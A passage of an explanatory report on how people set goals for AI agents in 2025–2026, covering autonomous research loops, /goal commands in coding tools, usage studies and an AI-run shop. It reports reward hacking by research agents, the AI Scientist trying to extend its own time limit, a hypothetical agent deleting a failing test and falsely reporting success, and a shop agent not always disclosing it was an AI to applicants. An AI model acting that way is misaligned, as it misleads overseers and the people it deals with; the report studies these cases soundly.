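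Another result from that autumn concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least cⁿ steps for some fixed c above 1. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. But complexity theorists had stated the hypothesis more than twenty years earlier, so the model didn't have to find a question worth answering.

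The person who sets the problem may contribute little mathematics. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, but didn't prove the hypothesis.

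In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis itself. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to a quotation in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An expert's guidance may be why this attempt succeeded, but two attempts three months apart aren't enough to establish that.

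Some researchers keep far more control. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) chose a calculation in particle physics and steered Claude Opus 4.5 through it with text prompts, without touching a file himself. They went through 110 drafts in two weeks on a paper that Schwartz estimates would normally take a year.

Giving an agent a named problem also doesn't commit it to a particular answer. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who for decades were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. An agent told to find the exponent could still succeed when that belief turned out to be false, unlike one told to prove it.

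### Measured quantities and the order never to stop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a small project that lets an agent experiment on a language model overnight. The project has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first holds the data and the test, and nobody changes it. The agent edits the second, which contains the model and its training program. The user edits only the third, a page of instructions called program.md.

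The agent's goal is to get the lowest possible "validation bits per byte", a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives a text of B bytes the probability P, the score is −log₂(P)/B. A model that gave every byte a 50% chance would score 1. The agent repeats this loop:

1. Change the training file to try an idea, and save the new version.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
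3. Read the new score.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved enough to justify it. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.
5. Return to step 1.

A version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers includes a sample log of this process. The unchanged program scores 1.859, and lower scores are better. The agent first increases a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The score improves to 1.840, so the agent keeps the change. Next it swaps one mathematical function in the model for another. The score worsens to 1.870, so the agent returns to the previous version. Then it doubles the model's width, the computer runs out of memory, and the agent records a crash and moves on. At about twelve experiments an hour, it can try roughly 100 ideas overnight.

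The instructions include the words "NEVER STOP", which Verdent also quotes from Karpathy's original file. Once the loop has started, the agent must not ask whether to continue, and if it runs out of ideas it must think harder. The Apple version adds, "The loop runs until the human interrupts you, period." Only the individual experiments have a time limit, although Fortune (2026) relays an analyst's description of the file as containing a rule for when the agent should stop looping and report its results.

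Real text is never perfectly predictable, so bits per byte has a lower limit somewhere above zero. Nobody knows exactly where that limit is, and the instructions set no level that counts as enough. They do place a modest restraint on how the agent pursues the goal. An improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds twenty lines of ugly code, but it is always worth keeping if it comes from deleting code.

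Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training 11% faster, according to Fortune. Some critics said he had done little more than rediscover older methods of automatic tuning. That seems fair for a change such as a new learning rate, which an ordinary search program could find. But the agent can also rewrite the model's code, while such a program can only vary the settings it is given.

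Luck is a bigger problem, because two training runs of the same program can give slightly different scores, so some useless changes will look like improvements. If chance were the only difference between runs, about half of all useless changes would beat a typical starting score. The more experiments an agent runs, the more of these false improvements it can collect. The agent may also gradually fit the model to the text used in the test.

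Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* guarded against this in a much larger experiment in August 2026. The AI company ran 153 trials with 18 models, each on eight powerful processors and without internet access. The agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to an error of 3.28. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on random seeds it couldn't choose and get an average error below 3.27859. That small margin cut the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand.

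This goal combines a satisficer's target with a maximiser's. The agent only has to get the error below a threshold and earns no credit for lowering it further, but it can always try to get there in fewer steps. Each agent was told to "never stop, never ask for input" through a goal command, a feature that keeps a coding tool working on one objective.

The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 came second with 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after 24 hours and made the rest of its progress over the following week. By contrast, agents in RE-Bench, the 2024 test of AI research, had made poor use of extra time. The comparison somewhat favors Fable 5, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

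Prime Intellect's instructions overestimated the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, including most of those near the top of the ranking, the agents measured the variation themselves without being told to. The weaker models often rejected an idea after a single bad result or a crash they had caused.

An agent pushing a number down, however, may not be doing the research that the number is supposed to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem from AI safety: how can a weak model train a stronger one? Their score was the share of a performance gap that the agents recovered. If W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers, and S is its accuracy with the agents' method, then:

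score = (S − W) / (C − W)

If W is 60% and C is 80%, a score of 0.23 means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the agents could invent new methods and submit unlimited answers for scoring.

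Wen and colleagues also found a lot of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it is meant to measure. On maths questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On coding questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct. They also tried many random seeds and picked the ones that happened to score well. Because of this, the researchers developed the methods on a third dataset, which covered people's preferences between chat replies.

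The best method also worked on the maths and coding data, but another of the agents' methods failed on code. When the researchers adapted one of the top ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also shows that people could usefully assign research directions and let the agents decide how to pursue them. Agents that each received a different direction improved faster and reached a higher final score than agents left to choose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. But when people prescribed the steps of the work, the agents tended to do worse.

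### Agents that choose the questions

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tried to automate the choice of research idea too. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with a program written by people, such as one that trains a small language model. The system proposes research ideas, rates them and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then edits the program, runs experiments and writes a paper, which another language model reviews. It can use the results to propose more ideas, so the process has no natural end point. Sakana put the cost at about $15 per paper. When some experiments ran out of time, the system tried to extend its time limit instead of making the code faster.

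Outsiders were less impressed by the research itself. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that 5 of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. The system also labelled well-known techniques as new ideas, a serious weakness in an agent meant to choose its own questions.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system, which did better with human reviewers. Sakana submitted three papers it had written to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. This is better evidence than a review by another language model, but people had picked the three papers from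 a larger set, and workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference.

More recent systems often generate hypotheses in pursuit of a goal someone else set. One of the tasks in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, uses Karpathy's set-up, in which the agent can edit only one file and has to minimise one number.

An instruction file on the website skills.sh, also called *Autoresearch*, covers more of the research process, from reviewing the literature to publishing a paper. It instructs the agent to "make as much research progress as possible on your own". It doesn't define a measure of progress, but it requires the agent to give its owner frequent presentations so that the owner can redirect it. Because anyone can write such instructions, the file is evidence that some people want to delegate research this way, but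 not that doing so works.

Whether agents can come up with good new questions is still hard to judge. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, though the company acknowledges that the task may be the reason, since an agent can keep earning credit by adjusting familiar methods. The autumn's proofs make it difficult to argue that models can't have new ideas, because people had failed for years to solve those problems. But people had already identified all of those problems as important.

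### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes the longer-term aim as an AI that conducts original research from start to finish.

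On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such tasks are longer than agents could manage in 2024, but still bounded. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

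OpenAI's figures show a large increase in use. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But both figures measure how much the agents ran, so they include time spent on bad ideas.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, and researchers increasingly gave the agents longer and higher-level tasks. But high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This measure probably understates their part in planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also states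 that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

People also had to intervene in the work itself, at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs correcting during a day-long task is not ready to run a year-long research programme. OpenAI nevertheless reports strong progress toward the 2028 target, while some people in the industry want to slow down automated AI research.

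### Why checkable problems came first

Most of the publicly visible growth has been in assignments to solve a named problem or improve a measured quantity. Within one month, AI systems proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and determined the exponent of matrix multiplication. Work on measured quantities grew from Karpathy's overnight experiments in March to Prime Intellect's week-long runs in August. There is much less evidence that people have given agents whole research agendas. However, nobody has published a count of research assignments by type, and successful proofs attract more attention than failed attempts or routine work.

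Checking is a large part of the explanation. Rare errors add up over a long job, as Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023, but with a reliable check, failed attempts waste only time and money. If each of n independent attempts has a chance q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 99.3% when q is 1% and n is 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, and for some problems q may be close to zero, as Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis suggest. But a check like Lean lets people run an agent for days without reading everything it tries. Developers can also use such checks to reward a model during training, so models get far more practice at problems with checkable answers.

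A score is a weaker check than a proof, because an agent can raise it through luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main work in automated safety research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve on without cheating. A measure for a research agenda would have to include whether each question was worth asking, which scientists can disagree about for years after the question is answered.

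## What usage records and goal commands show about ordinary use, 2025 to 2026

The organisers of the experiments described so far chose goals to test agents, entertain an audience or produce a famous proof, but paying customers have other priorities. Many use agents through coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both companies have studied their own records to find out what people ask for. Users are clearly handing over bigger jobs and approving fewer individual steps, but it is much harder to tell whether the jobs are also more open-ended.

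### Longer turns and bigger tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops. A turn starts when the user sends an instruction and ends when the model finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

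This growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that regular users tried more ambitious tasks as they came to trust the product. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from their holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

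A long turn doesn't always mean the task is ambitious. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. In another 7%, people already had enough help to carry on alone, so they chose when to stop Claude themselves, whatever the original instruction said.

These figures measure how long the agent runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a person. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that people give models less independence than the models can handle. That is plausible, but comparing the two measures can't show how much less, because a model may do five hours of human work in a few minutes.

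*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's main study, used a small model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each Codex request. The share of individual users in the sample who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The paper describes the growth since the start of the year as nearly tenfold, but measured from December it is about twelvefold. Over the same period, the share with at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

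The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. Johnston and colleagues checked the estimates against 1,000 programming contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The correlation shows that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are a poor check on estimates of a full day's work. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), calls the estimates "directional rather than exact".

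The 25.6% also counts users rather than requests, so it can rise when people send more requests, even if the requests get no bigger. If a share s of requests are worth more than eight hours, and a user sends n independent requests in a month, the chance that at least one is worth more than eight hours is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a thousand, someone who sends 21 requests has a 2.1% chance, and someone who sends 296 has a 25.6% chance. Sending fourteen times as many requests would therefore produce the same rise. An increase that large in five months seems unlikely for ordinary users, so tasks probably did grow, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

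Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but few people were using it. Among individuals who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. The share was 17.3% for users in outside organisations and close to 100% for OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI's staff also used it very differently from users in outside organisations. In one week in June, 28.6% of the staff had five or more agents working at the same time, whereas about two-thirds of the outside users never had two. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work running in a day. For the top 1%, the figure was about 71 hours, which requires several agents working in parallel. Other users may be heading the same way, but the difference may equally arise because OpenAI's staff pay nothing for extra use and have colleagues to teach them.

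This does not show that goals became open-ended. Moving a large program to a new language would easily take a person more than eight hours, but it is still a bounded job. Johnston and colleagues asked the model how many minutes a person would need to complete each request. That question has no right answer for a request like "get more people to visit my website", which has no end point. The method could record such a goal only by treating it as a job of definite length.

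In May, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work. Johnston and colleagues take this to mean that users ask for the broadest part of a job at the start and then make narrower corrections. Users who work this way still decide, request by request, what the agent should do next.

### Who plans the work

Anthropic's June 2026 study of planning and execution decisions in Claude Code uses sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

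Suppose the snack shop's owner wants a program that reorders crisps. The owner decides that the program should email the supplier when ten packets are left, and that the job is done once a test order goes through. Both are planning decisions. Claude handles the execution by choosing the programming language, writing the code and running the commands.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. If open-ended goals are common anywhere in these records, they are probably common in those sessions, because an agent with an open-ended goal has to plan for itself. But a person can delegate most of the planning without setting an open-ended goal. If someone asks for a working budget app and leaves every detail to Claude, the job still ends when the app works.

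The study also offers some evidence that clear instructions are associated with longer stretches of independent work. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precisely the user framed requests and what they asked Claude to verify. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. The gap held within every kind of work. This is only a correlation, but if long work usually came from vague and sweeping goals, novices' prompts should have led to more actions than experts' prompts.

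Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while running and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic's estimate of what the average job would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%. Jobs would become bigger and more varied if deployers were working up to handing over a whole business, but also if they never meant to go that far.

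About 7.7% of sessions had "no clear goal". The study recorded whether goals were clear, but not whether they had an end point. A goal like "make this shop as profitable as possible" is clear but open-ended, so the 7.7% isn't a count of open-ended goals.

### Less approval, more interruption

People also changed how they supervised the work. By default, Claude Code asks before each action. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

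Anthropic's explanation, which fits both trends, is that beginners check each step beforehand, while regular users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions are those who didn't give up, and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show that experience changes people's habits, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time.

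Claude also leaves some decisions to the user. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to let the user choose between several approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so a user who gives Claude Code an open-ended goal may be asked to make it more specific.

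Claude Code is only one product, so Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of them. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none, while its classifications of no human involvement were almost always correct. The share was 87% for the simplest work and 67% for complex work.

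Anthropic grouped similar actions and scored their independence from 1 to 10. One of the most independent groups, at 7.7, was agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. This is the clearest sign of an open-ended goal in any of these records, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Other high-scoring groups were checking that systems were running (8.0), sending meeting reminders (7.6) and watching an inbox for urgent messages (7.5). There is a limit to how well an agent can do these ongoing jobs, whereas it can always seek more profit, so a high independence score is weak evidence of which kind of goal an agent has.

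### How the goal commands work

In spring 2026 OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex, which lets a user set an objective that Codex keeps pursuing from one turn to the next. Claude Code has a command of the same name.

Both resemble a trick that programmers had been using for months. In July 2025 Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, shared a single line of code that gave a coding agent the same file of instructions each time it finished. According to Dex's *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), this "Ralph Wiggum technique" went viral in the last week of 2025. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* describes the method as running the agent until its work passes a check that "can't lie", such as a software test.

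Huntley's line of code, however, contained no check. It repeated forever, as BabyAGI had in 2023, so an agent that had finished would get the same instructions again. The user had to put any tests in the instructions and stop the program by hand.

OpenAI's version added a way to finish. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls it the company's own version of the Ralph loop. It works roughly like this:

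1. The user types a goal, which serves both as the first prompt and as the test of completion.
2. Codex works for a turn, and the program adds up the time and tokens used. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)
3. If the model judges that it has met the goal, it marks the goal as complete and the loop ends.
4. If not, the program sends a prompt to continue, and Codex starts another turn.
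5. The loop also ends if Codex uses up its token budget, when the user has set one.

The user can pause, resume or clear the goal at any time. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), a description of the program's code, reports that the model can create a goal and mark it complete but can't pause or resume one. If the model uses no tools during a turn, the program doesn't automatically start the next one. This stops an agent with nothing left to do from chatting to itself at the user's expense. The agents Claudius and Seymour Cash chatted in a similar way at night in Anthropic's shop.

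Claude Code uses a second model to judge whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's instructions for the command, a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation after each turn and returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". A "not yet met" verdict includes a reason, which guides the next turn.

| | Who decides that the work is finished | What else can end it |
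|---|---|---|
| Huntley's loop | Nobody | The user stops the program |
| Codex | The model that does the work | The user clears the goal, or the token budget runs out |
| Claude Code | A second model | The user clears the goal, a turn or time limit passes, or the second model judges the goal impossible |

A separate judge should make it harder for an agent to claim success too early, but Claude Code's judge can't open files or run tests, so it relies on what appears in the conversation. If an agent deleted a failing test and then reported that all the tests passed, the judge might well accept the report. Anthropic advises users to state how Claude should prove the result and what it must not change along the way.

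### Goals that tell an agent what is enough

OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends typing a goal after /goal that is bigger than one prompt but "smaller than an open-ended backlog". The goal should have one objective and one stopping condition, with "done" defined before Codex starts. The guide warns against using the command for a loose list of unrelated work.

One of the guide's examples is improving a set of prompts, which an agent could do forever. OpenAI suggests telling Codex to keep editing until the prompts reach a target score on a set of tests, and then to stop. This is a satisficer's rule, because if the target is 90%, prompts that score 91% end the job, even if another week of work might have produced 97%. OpenAI's *Prompting* gives a similar example, in which Codex has to get a home page ready to use in under one second.

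Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released a month or two earlier, runs an almost identical loop, but with an instruction never to stop. That one-line difference determines whether the agent is a satisficer or closer to a maximiser.

OpenAI's reasons seem practical and unrelated to limiting an agent's ambition. The company describes /goal as a background task that the user doesn't need to watch, and an agent can work unwatched only if it can tell whether it has succeeded. A clear end point also lets the user check that they are paying for progress. People therefore have more reason to set a stopping condition when they leave an agent alone for longer.

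The guide also recommends the command for games and prototypes where Codex can "keep improving a working artifact", a task with no natural end. But it suggests counting the job as done when the game starts and behaves as expected.

Anthropic's examples include working through a list of reported software faults until it is empty. An empty list is both the end point and the best possible result, but the agent may never reach it. Suppose the list has 40 faults and the agent fixes ten a day. If users report four new ones a day, the list will be empty in about a week. If they report ten a day, it will never get any shorter and the job will continue indefinitely.

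Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* puts systems that take on a whole backlog at the top of one of its scales. A coordinating agent turns a list or a schedule into continuous work, and people step in only when something fails. Such a system never finishes, but a person still decides what goes on the list. If the agent also wrote the list, its goal would be much closer to open-ended.

Finding bugs in a program is an open-ended job because no one can be sure of having found the last one. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits turned it into a series of bounded jobs. Their *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that they got the best results when they wrote the goal as specific success criteria. For one goal, Codex had to turn each project's known security flaws into search rules, each of which had to flag the flawed version of the code but not the repaired one.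 The rules then found 11 possible variants of those flaws across several projects.

The firm rarely types the command itself, though. It recommends letting Codex set the goal through a tool, and OpenAI's guide also suggests discussing the work first and then asking Codex to set a goal. The agent then defines "done", which is a planning decision. According to patleeman, OpenAI tells the model to create a goal only when someone explicitly asks for one, so an ordinary task shouldn't become a standing objective. But a user who skims the goal may not notice how much the agent has committed to.

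A goal of this kind comes close to giving an agent limited ambition for one job. The target caps the result, the token budget limits some of the resources the agent uses, and the constraints protect everything else. The user sets all of these limits, and without them neither command requires the agent to stop once it has done enough. In August 2026 Prime Intellect used a goal command to tell its research agents never to stop, and some of them worked for a week.

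The guides are good evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic think works and of what most users will copy, but they can't show what people actually type. If someone told Claude Code to make as much money as possible, the second model would presumably keep returning "not yet met" or label the goal impossible. Neither company has published how often users set goals like that.

### Why companies keep their agents on short jobs

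Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, so both have reason to show that customers trust their products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent source. The team, mostly from universities, surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were already in use or in trials. They also interviewed the developers of 20 such systems.

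In the survey, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps medical staff get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each part, but it can't change the objective or the order. Only one of the 20 systems could explore freely, and it did so in a closed test environment, with automatic checks before any change to the real environment.

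Drexler's 2019 prediction fits these systems well. They are services of limited scope, and people get agents to do more by adding a step to the sequence.

The results may already be out of date, because Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, before the growth in eight-hour requests and before the /goal commands. They found many of their participants through their own professional networks, and only 60 people answered the question about steps. They don't present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

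A newer record covers far more people and still shows mostly routine work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in more than 600,000 organisations. About half of the use was for business operations and writing. People often asked for reports, checklists and presentations, which are all finite tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* describes similar use by its reporter, who has agents fill in expense reports, sort email, book hair appointments and report stolen parcels.

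Companies may give agents short jobs because the agents are unreliable, or because short jobs are what they want. If reliability is the reason, the limits should loosen as models improve. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was developers' biggest problem and that teams dealt with it by restricting what their agents could do, which supports the first explanation. But developers also reported that most work outside programming is hard to check automatically, and that feedback can be slow. An insurer's decision, for example, might not arrive for weeks. Better models alone won't solve these problems. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

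### What people want to hand over

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask people what they would want from an agent that could do the whole job. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults on nearly that question between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, health and personal finance, which gave 2,601 answers.

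| If an AI could do this task completely, how much would you want it to do? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Even when asked to imagine an agent that could do everything, people wanted to hand over the whole task in only 15% of answers. The share was highest for communication, at 25.3%, and only 10.0% for mental health and emotional support, where nearly a third wanted no automation. People may not have managed to imagine a perfectly capable agent. Those who trusted AI more also wanted more automation, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for age, income, experience with AI and other factors. If trust grows as agents become more reliable, the 15% may rise.

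People who wanted some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that these participants often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming one. In about 66% of the usable answers, participants asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they wanted the AI to do the task itself. Some asked for both.

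That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. People explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule the AI's actions in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have assumed they could, but someone who writes "help me plan my trip" hasn't necessarily thought about who should have the final say. Also, only one researcher sorted the answers.

All the participants had used AI before, about 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and most were under 45. They were probably keener on agents than the general public, who may be even more reluctant than they were to hand over whole tasks.

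Companies have only a weak financial reason to push for more automation. The median participant said they would pay $5 a month to automate a task. Participants who wanted more automation were more likely to be willing to pay something, but those who were willing didn't offer more than other willing participants. What people say they would pay is often a poor guide to what they do pay, particularly for products they have never used.

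"Bounded autonomy" also differs from a bounded goal. An agent told to increase its owner's savings as much as possible, but to ask before each transfer, has limited autonomy and an open-ended goal. An agent that pays one electricity bill without asking is acting autonomously on a bounded goal. The survey covered tasks such as booking a trip or translating a text, so its results show how much of a task people would delegate, not whether they would like an agent to pursue a goal that never ends.

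### The use that nobody has counted

None of these studies measured the share of goals without an end point. The usage studies also left out much of the work that agents do with nobody present:

| Study | Main sample | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions; 998,481 actions by other companies' agents | Links between those actions, and tasks that only a few customers do |
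| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions | All sessions that run without a user present |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Codex users, with 0.1% of individual accounts for the size of tasks | Batch jobs, from the figures on running time |

This gap is serious because open-ended goals suit unattended use. Someone at a computer can type the next instruction whenever the agent stops, but someone who wants an agent to build an audience or run a shop overnight has to start it and leave. Anthropic acknowledges that the unattended use it excluded in June is "a substantial share of activity".

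The February study included unattended agents among its million or so actions, but it looked at each action separately. An agent might send the same email to a wholesaler whether it was filling one order or trying to dominate the local snack market. Anthropic also drops any group of actions that comes from too few customers, to protect their privacy. If only a handful of companies had told an agent to maximise profit, the published results might not show it.

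Johnston and colleagues recorded how long tasks would take, and Anthropic recorded who made the decisions, including the decision about what counts as done, but neither recorded whether anyone had made that decision at all. Anthropic's method could probably be extended to cover this, since the model that reads each session could also look for a stated end point or a level that counts as enough. Until a company counts how many sessions have one, including unattended sessions, the usage records provide strong evidence that people give agents longer and larger jobs, but almost no evidence about whether they give them open-ended ones.

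## A shop and a café with leases and staff, 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each. Like Claudius in Anthropic's office, the agents had to make a profit. They also had to hire people, deal with city officials and attract customers who didn't already work in the building. (The company has given agents four radio stations to run as well, but a radio station doesn't need anyone to unlock the door each morning.)

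### Andon Market

Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease on Union Street, in a wealthy part of San Francisco, for $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives Luna's mission as "turn a profit". Backlund told Good Morning America that the prompt was fairly simple.

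It isn't clear whether Luna chose to open a shop. In a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs wrote that it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. But Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), described the mission as opening a physical store. Luna certainly had authority over most of the later planning decisions. According to Sources, these included stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and the choice of staff.

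Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It then inspected their work through the shop's security cameras and left a review, Blockworks reports. It also advertised for shop assistants, held about 20 video interviews with its camera off and hired two people, according to Blockchain.News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store* (2026). When one applicant asked about the missing video, Luna said it was an AI. It didn't always tell applicants this, according to *An AI built a boutique with $100,000*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting.

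The agent searched the internet for stock and settled on candles, books, granola bars, honey and clothes with its own smiley-face logo. Some of the logos were misprinted as plain circles. The New York Times found far too many candles and prices that were high even for San Francisco, such as $28 for a mug, $14 for some pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap. The founders wanted people to talk to the agent, so there were no price tags, and customers had to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna for prices.

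Luna was worse at routine management. Nobody turned up to work on the opening weekend, and later in April another scheduling mix-up closed the shop for three days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

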